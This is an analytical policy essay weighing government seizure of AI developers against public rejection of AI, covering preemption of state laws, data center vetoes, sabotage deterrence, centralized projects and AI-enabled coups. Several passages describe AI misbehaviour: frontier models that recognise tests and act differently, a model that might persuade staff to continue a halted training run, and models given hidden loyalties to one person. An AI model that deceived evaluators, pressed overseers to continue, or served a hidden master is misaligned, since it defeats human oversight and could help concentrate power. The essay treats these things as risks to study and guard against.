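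Governments have often avoided suppliers they see as arms of another state. Australia and Taiwan barred the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, mainly out of fear that China's government could get the data. American companies have had the same problem. In December 2013 Brazil chose Sweden's Saab over Boeing for a fighter contract worth about $4.5 billion, and a Brazilian official, speaking anonymously, blamed revelations about NSA spying.

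A German hospital or an Indian bank that buys from an American AI developer has two reasons to want a second supplier, even if neither makes it angry. The NSA uses Anthropic's technology, and the June order showed that the US government can cut off every foreign customer within days. These reasons become stronger as the US government takes more control, and a seizure would put foreign sales at risk.

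### How a government can shield developers from the public

The clearest American attempt to protect AI developers from hostile state laws is an executive order that Trump signed in December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome, and asked officials to draft a national law that would override state rules. The government also supported AI companies in a copyright case in September 2026.

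An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade courts or Congress to override it. Congress had already resisted doing so in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The order also said the proposed national law should not override state rules on data center infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. It therefore protects developers from rules about models but leaves towns able to block data centers, which is the power they actually use. When TIME asked Trump about a poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centers, he argued that the buildings lower local taxes and cited Loudoun County, Virginia.

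The federal government can also get around local vetoes by leasing its own land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centers. Town zoning has much less force there. But these centers still need power lines and water from the surrounding area, and most planned data centers are on private land.

Nuclear power shows how hard it is to exclude US states from regulation completely. Federal law gave Washington sole authority over reactor safety, but in 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep its moratorium on new plants because the state had an economic reason for it. A state could similarly defend limits on data centers by citing electricity bills, even if Congress barred states from regulating AI models.

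Overriding local votes might also strengthen the opposition. If Washington took away the local vote, people's main remaining way to object would be their vote for senator. That could make AI a bigger concern for voters in national elections, where it is still a minor issue.

### How developers try to avoid both outcomes

Developers have tried to make themselves less attractive targets in several ways, and most of these reduce one danger while increasing another.

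Sharing wealth could give a developer some political protection. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that a fund would mainly protect AI companies from regulation and Chinese competition, since a government with a stake would want them to survive. The oil industry offers some evidence that early concessions help, since Aramco's equal profit split with Saudi Arabia may have delayed nationalization for decades. But Aramco gave up half its profits, whereas a $6 check might only remind people how much the owners were keeping. A politician who gets 5 percent without resistance may also demand more.

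Selling stock widely gives more people a reason to oppose confiscation. Britain's Conservative government sold British Gas to millions of small investors in 1986, partly for this reason, and Labour governments left it private. But many of those investors soon sold their shares, and polls in recent years have found majorities for public ownership of energy. An American developer would find it harder to gain this protection, because the richest tenth of households own close to nine-tenths of the stock that households hold. Small investors who lose money may also turn against the company. At Anthropic, small investors have little influence because the founders can outvote them with a special share.

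Political spending has probably been the least successful method. Developers hope it will win them friendly legislators and a single set of national rules. In the 2026 midterms it often gave opponents something to campaign against, and in the most expensive House primary it did not gain them an ally. It may still work on questions that voters don't follow, such as the details of a bill.

By asking for regulation, a developer can accept restrictions that it could not accept alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as saying that the company will let outside evaluators in but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A law could require the whole industry to slow down. But critics may use the request for regulation against the company. Ackerman cites a bill that Anthropic supports, under which regulators could block models that threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or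 cause $1 billion in damage. He concludes that Anthropic wants permission to kill up to 50. This accusation is easy to repeat, but it is unfair, because a threshold for one kind of intervention does not make smaller harms legal.

Warnings about danger can also encourage a state to seize an AI developer. Porcaro notes that AI companies have spent years telling the public that nobody should trust them to hold this power alone, and a government might one day agree. Anthropic told investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). A developer that stopped warning people would avoid some of these risks, but it would look much worse after an accident.

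Doing security work for the state gives officials what they want without a takeover, but it also makes the military depend on the developer, which is one of the recognized triggers for seizure. The best protection is probably to be one of several suppliers. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer rely on a single provider. Anthropic lost business, but the change also removed one reason for the Pentagon to seize the company.

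### Conditions that favor each outcome

The table shows which way each condition would push, based on the mechanisms above. It does not estimate how likely each condition is, and several could hold at once.

| More likely | Condition | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | In a war, one developer has models that nobody else can match, and it refuses important uses | The military has no other supplier, while the refusal may win the developer public sympathy |
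| Seizure | Share prices collapse while the government still depends on the models | Compensation is cheap, and a takeover looks like a rescue |
| Rejection | Washington overrides local votes on data centers while electricity bills rise | Opponents lose their local veto and turn to national politics |
| Rejection | Developers accept every military request | Officials have no reason to seize them, but staff, some customers and foreign buyers lose trust |
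| Both | Layoffs spread, and voters blame the developers | Politicians can win votes by taking the companies or by restricting them |
| Both | A developer's own model causes a disaster | Officials want control of the models, and much of the public wants them shut down |
| Neither | Most households receive large payments from AI profits that politicians cannot easily cancel | People have a reason to keep the companies in business, and the state gets money without having to run them |
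| Neither | Several developers supply the government under published rules, and towns keep their vetoes | The government can replace a supplier that refuses, and opponents can win locally without a national ban |

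## What seizure or rejection would do to catastrophic risk

A seizure would probably make some disasters less likely and others more likely. The effect of public rejection depends mostly on how governments and researchers use the resulting delay. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI, distinguish four dangers. Loss of control means AI systems pursue their own goals and people cannot stop them. Misuse includes terrorists building a biological weapon with AI's help. The other two are war between great powers and lock-in, such as a dictatorship nobody can remove. Barnett and Scher rated how much of each danger would remain under four arrangements.

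| Arrangement | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation of private developers | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Rivals threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgments, and the halt that Barnett and Scher favor is rated best. Still, the row for a national project usefully outlines the argument about seizure. They expect a government to keep dangerous models away from terrorists but also to race other countries, which would leave the danger of losing control as high as before.

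### Security, racing and room to slow down

The most straightforward benefit claimed for seizure is better protection of model weights. Suppose four developers each have a 10 percent chance of having their weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. A single government project would be safer even if its higher profile raised its risk to 30 percent. But if the government instead guarded all four companies well enough to cut each one's risk to 3 percent, the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 11 percent without seizure. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also argues that a single project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks.

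A seizure could also end the race between American developers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company weaken its own safeguards if a less cautious competitor was overtaking it. A single project could set one standard for everyone. However, competition gives companies reasons to expose each other's failures and to look responsible. Regulation could also limit the race while leaving several companies in business.

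In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate the chance of catastrophic harm from 24 AI risks by 2030. With no new safeguards, the experts put the chance from competition between developers or states at 16.6 percent. With pragmatic safeguards, that estimate fell to 10 percent or less, while the estimate for centralized power stayed above 10 percent. This is a reason to hesitate before centralizing power to stop a race. The figures cover much more than extinction, though, because the study counted $100 billion of financial damage as catastrophic, which is less than Hurricane Katrina caused.

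The third claimed benefit is time to slow down, which depends on the American lead over China. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and gains four more by pooling its companies' compute. It could spend ten months on safety without falling behind. But if China responds by pooling its own compute and gains five months, the lead shrinks to five months, one less than before the seizure. The Chinese government could respond quickly, since it already steers its developers without owning them. A president who had justified the takeover as the way to beat China would also find it hard to announce a pause.

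### What a central project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features, based partly on interviews with experts, meant to make a centralized government AI project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development.

Her rules for pausing are the most detailed. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once by telling a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it tried to persuade them to continue. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. At set points, such as before training and before the project used a model internally, the staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. A civilian board of technical experts would have to approve the step by a supermajority, and Congress would have to give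 the board this authority by law.

The other features are:

- reporting channels for dangerous abilities and for dissent, with protection for whistleblowers;
- auditors, and a separate team that only estimates risk, so that people who want to proceed do not grade their own work;
- a group that follows rivals' progress and plans for crises;
- a laboratory that develops ways to verify international agreements;
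- limits on how much research the project hands over to AI.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that developers may be able to train a very advanced model before anyone can write a convincing safety case for it. Testing is not enough, because frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). She concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. A project that followed her rules might therefore stop for years, which most advocates of a takeover do not intend. A takeover during a crisis would probably also start before Congress had created the board.

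She leaves the danger of concentrated power out of her proposal. Her board could stop an unsafe model, but it would have no authority over a president who used a safe one to stay in office.

### Why the coup report covers officials as well as executives

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups identifies three ways in which AI that outperforms the best human experts could help a small group take over a country.

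The first is open loyalty to one person. Dictators have always needed soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders, but machines that obey one leader could replace them. The second is secret loyalty, in which a model appears to serve the public but works for someone else. An executive could have AI researchers build this loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to its successors until the military was using one of them. The third is exclusive access, in which a few people have far better AI than everyone else and use it to outmaneuver or hack their opponents.

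Company leaders are the most likely to make AI secretly loyal to them, because they control its training. Heads of state and military officials have less need for secrecy because they can demand access to the best models on national security grounds, and a president can argue that military robots should obey the commander in chief. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that such an arrangement might be completely legal under current US law. Human soldiers in the US, by contrast, expect one another to uphold the Constitution.

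Davidson thinks AI makes an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their own power, considerably more plausible. Venezuela is his main example of one that happened without AI. A coup doesn't need the support of most of the army. Soldiers want to avoid fighting on the losing side, so a tenth of them can succeed if the rest believe the coup has already won.

A single national project would make all of this easier. No outside developer would know enough to check its models for secret loyalties, and no competitors would push it to share its best systems. The armed forces would also depend on one supplier. The project could be hard to restrain later, too. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI may decide what happens next worldwide. A government that can direct a developer could also demand exclusive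 access to its systems without owning it.

The coup report recommends that any central project have several overseers, including courts, legislators and preferably allied countries, and that militaries buy AI from more than one developer. It also recommends that companies write limits on use into government contracts, because a government cannot change a contract by itself. That protection can be weak, as when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and bought from a competitor.

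The report's scenarios are invented, and they require armies that have replaced many of their soldiers, which no army is close to doing. They also require hacking skill that frontier models have moved quickly toward since the report appeared. Forethought's best guess in 2024 was that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it called this very uncertain.

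### How rivals might react to a seizure

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage any country that tried to dominate the world through AI. If the United States built superintelligence and kept control of it, China would be at America's mercy. If the United States lost control, China would be in danger along with everyone else. Either way, China would have a reason to stop the project before superintelligence was built.

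Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could deter governments from seeking dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Rival states' spies could steal plans, their hackers could covertly spoil a training run, and an open cyberattack could disable a data center's cooling or power. Missiles would be a last resort, and burying data centers to protect them would make construction take three to five times as long. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because satellites could easily spot it and China would respond.

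Jason Ross Arnold objects in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments cannot see each other's progress well enough. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm leaves little physical evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost far less to develop than American ones. A government might therefore miss a real bid for dominance, or attack a harmless cloud-computing project.

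Some invented numbers show how serious false alarms could be. Suppose that a rival makes a real bid in 5 percent of years, that spies detect 90 percent of real bids, and that they raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

About two alarms in three would be false, although the spies are good at their job.

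Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt their plan. They want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke them and to let inspectors into data centers. They are right that their plan does not cause the problem. But in this reply they also concede that sabotage alone may not keep the peace, and rivals who expect to sabotage each other may not want inspectors inside.

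Deterrence also conflicts with the main benefit claimed for seizure, keeping foreign governments out of AI projects, because it works only while they can get in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that an attack is likely at present, because many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and neither the United States nor China would lightly bomb a nuclear power's computers. Either country might take that risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American seizure meant to win that race could start it by looking like preparation for war.

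### What delay would buy

Public rejection could reduce the danger by giving researchers more time to learn how to control AI before someone builds a model that they can't control. A shortage of compute slows developers but doesn't stop them, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. In a simple model, the delay in years is

d = ln k / ln g

where k is how many times more compute the developer planned to use than it got, and g is how many times less compute the same result takes each year. If local vetoes leave a developer with a quarter of the compute it wanted, and algorithms halve the need every year, the developer reaches its goal two years late. If algorithms improve fourfold a year, it is only one year late.

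After a two-year delay, more groups would be able to build or obtain the same model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that better algorithms, the spread of chips and the release of dangerous models could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. The delay would be very valuable if governments used it to build an inspection system, but if they only waited, they might have less control than before.

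Rejection can also give officials bargaining power. A developer that badly needs a site has a reason to accept conditions, and a state could in principle require outside safety tests before approving a data center that will train frontier models. Developers might sue, arguing that the state was using data center approvals to regulate models. So far officials have mostly used this power for other purposes. Pennsylvania's rules for data centers, for example, deal with electricity and water rather than what the models can do.

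### Badly aimed laws, relocation and secrecy

Most laws driven by public anger would do little to prevent catastrophe. A moratorium on data centers applies equally to those used to train dangerous models and those that store hospital records, and a ban on chatbots in schools doesn't affect what models developers train. Some laws could make oversight harder. If towns allow only small data centers, developers may spread a training run over many sites, which inspectors would have more trouble finding than a single huge complex.

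Developers might also move to less careful countries. German biotechnology companies moved abroad in the 1980s, though mostly to the United States, which had its own rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found that fewer than 30 percent of the countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how AI is deployed or for reporting incidents. The countries that could host a frontier developer may be better prepared than average, and US export controls would make the move difficult. The worst case is probably a move to an autocracy with plenty of electricity and no independent courts, where the ruler could seize the developer.

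A hostile public also gives developers a reason to hide what their models can do. A company may use its best model internally for months before releasing anything like it. When Forethought published its coup report in April 2025, no law required companies to tell the public what such internal models could do. If every frank warning leads to calls for a ban, executives may put less in writing and test less thoroughly. Fear of seizure creates the same incentive, since a developer that tells the government it has built a decisive weapon makes a takeover more likely. Protecting whistleblowers would help counter this secrecy in both cases.

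### The alternatives

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes that several governments share control of frontier AI. His allied public-private partnership would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. Compared with an American seizure, this would give other countries a say and make it harder for one president to command the technology alone. But if most of the computers were in the United States, a determined president could probably still take them.

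Belfield would also create an international agency to inspect AI development, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Countries without approved regulation could not import the best chips. Inspectors would keep a register of chips and send coded challenges to random ones. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The plan is plausible because only one to three companies can perform many of the steps in making AI chips. It would be much less effective if developers came to need far fewer chips, or if China made enough of its own.

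| Arrangement | What it needs | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Allied public-private partnership | Public money, allies' trust, companies willing to merge their projects | The host country takes control |
| International inspection | A chip register, access to data centers, China's participation | Secret training on unregistered chips |
| International halt | Agreement that the danger is serious, reliable inspection, perhaps decades of patience | A government cheats for military advantage |
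| Mutual threat of sabotage | Projects that rivals can see and damage, known limits | A false alarm leads to war |

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty without verification would be ineffective. That is a good reason to develop inspection methods first. Hastings-Woodhouse's verification laboratory would be useful under any of these arrangements, and the US government could set it up without seizing any developer.

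### Three questions that decide the answer

Whether seizure would reduce the total danger depends on how likely misaligned AI is (AI with goals its makers did not intend), how trustworthy the government is, and how far behind its rivals are. In simplified form, seizure helps if

M × s > G + W

where M is the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe under private developers, s is the share of that danger a government project would remove, and G and W are the added chances of a lasting dictatorship and a major war. The numbers below are invented.

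| Case | M | s | M × s | G + W | Does seizure help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment likely, government trustworthy, rivals far behind | 20% | 50% | 10% | 3% | Yes |
| Misalignment unlikely | 4% | 50% | 2% | 3% | No |
| Government untrustworthy | 20% | 50% | 10% | 12% | No |
| Rivals close behind | 20% | 10% | 2% | 5% | No |

Each of the last three cases changes one answer from the first case, and that change alone reverses the result. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than dictatorship would give M more weight.

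Nobody knows M. Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default outcome if companies build superintelligence soon. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament's estimate of roughly 3 percent for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. A high M also strengthens the case for public rejection, provided the delay leads to better safety research or an international agreement. If M is low, a ban would mostly deprive people of the medicines and wealth that AI might have produced.

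Trust in the government matters more for seizure than for rejection, because a ban does not hand the models to anyone. It still matters somewhat for a ban, since officials have to enforce it on their own armed forces as well as on companies. The current president's character is a poor guide to whether the government can be trusted with seized models, because a project that lasts ten years will pass to at least one successor.

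A long lead over rivals makes both seizure and rejection safer. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in their critique of the deterrence plan, put the United States and China only months apart. If China is six months behind and keeps going, a one-year American ban delays the world's most advanced AI by only six months and leaves China in front. A full year's delay would require China to stop too.
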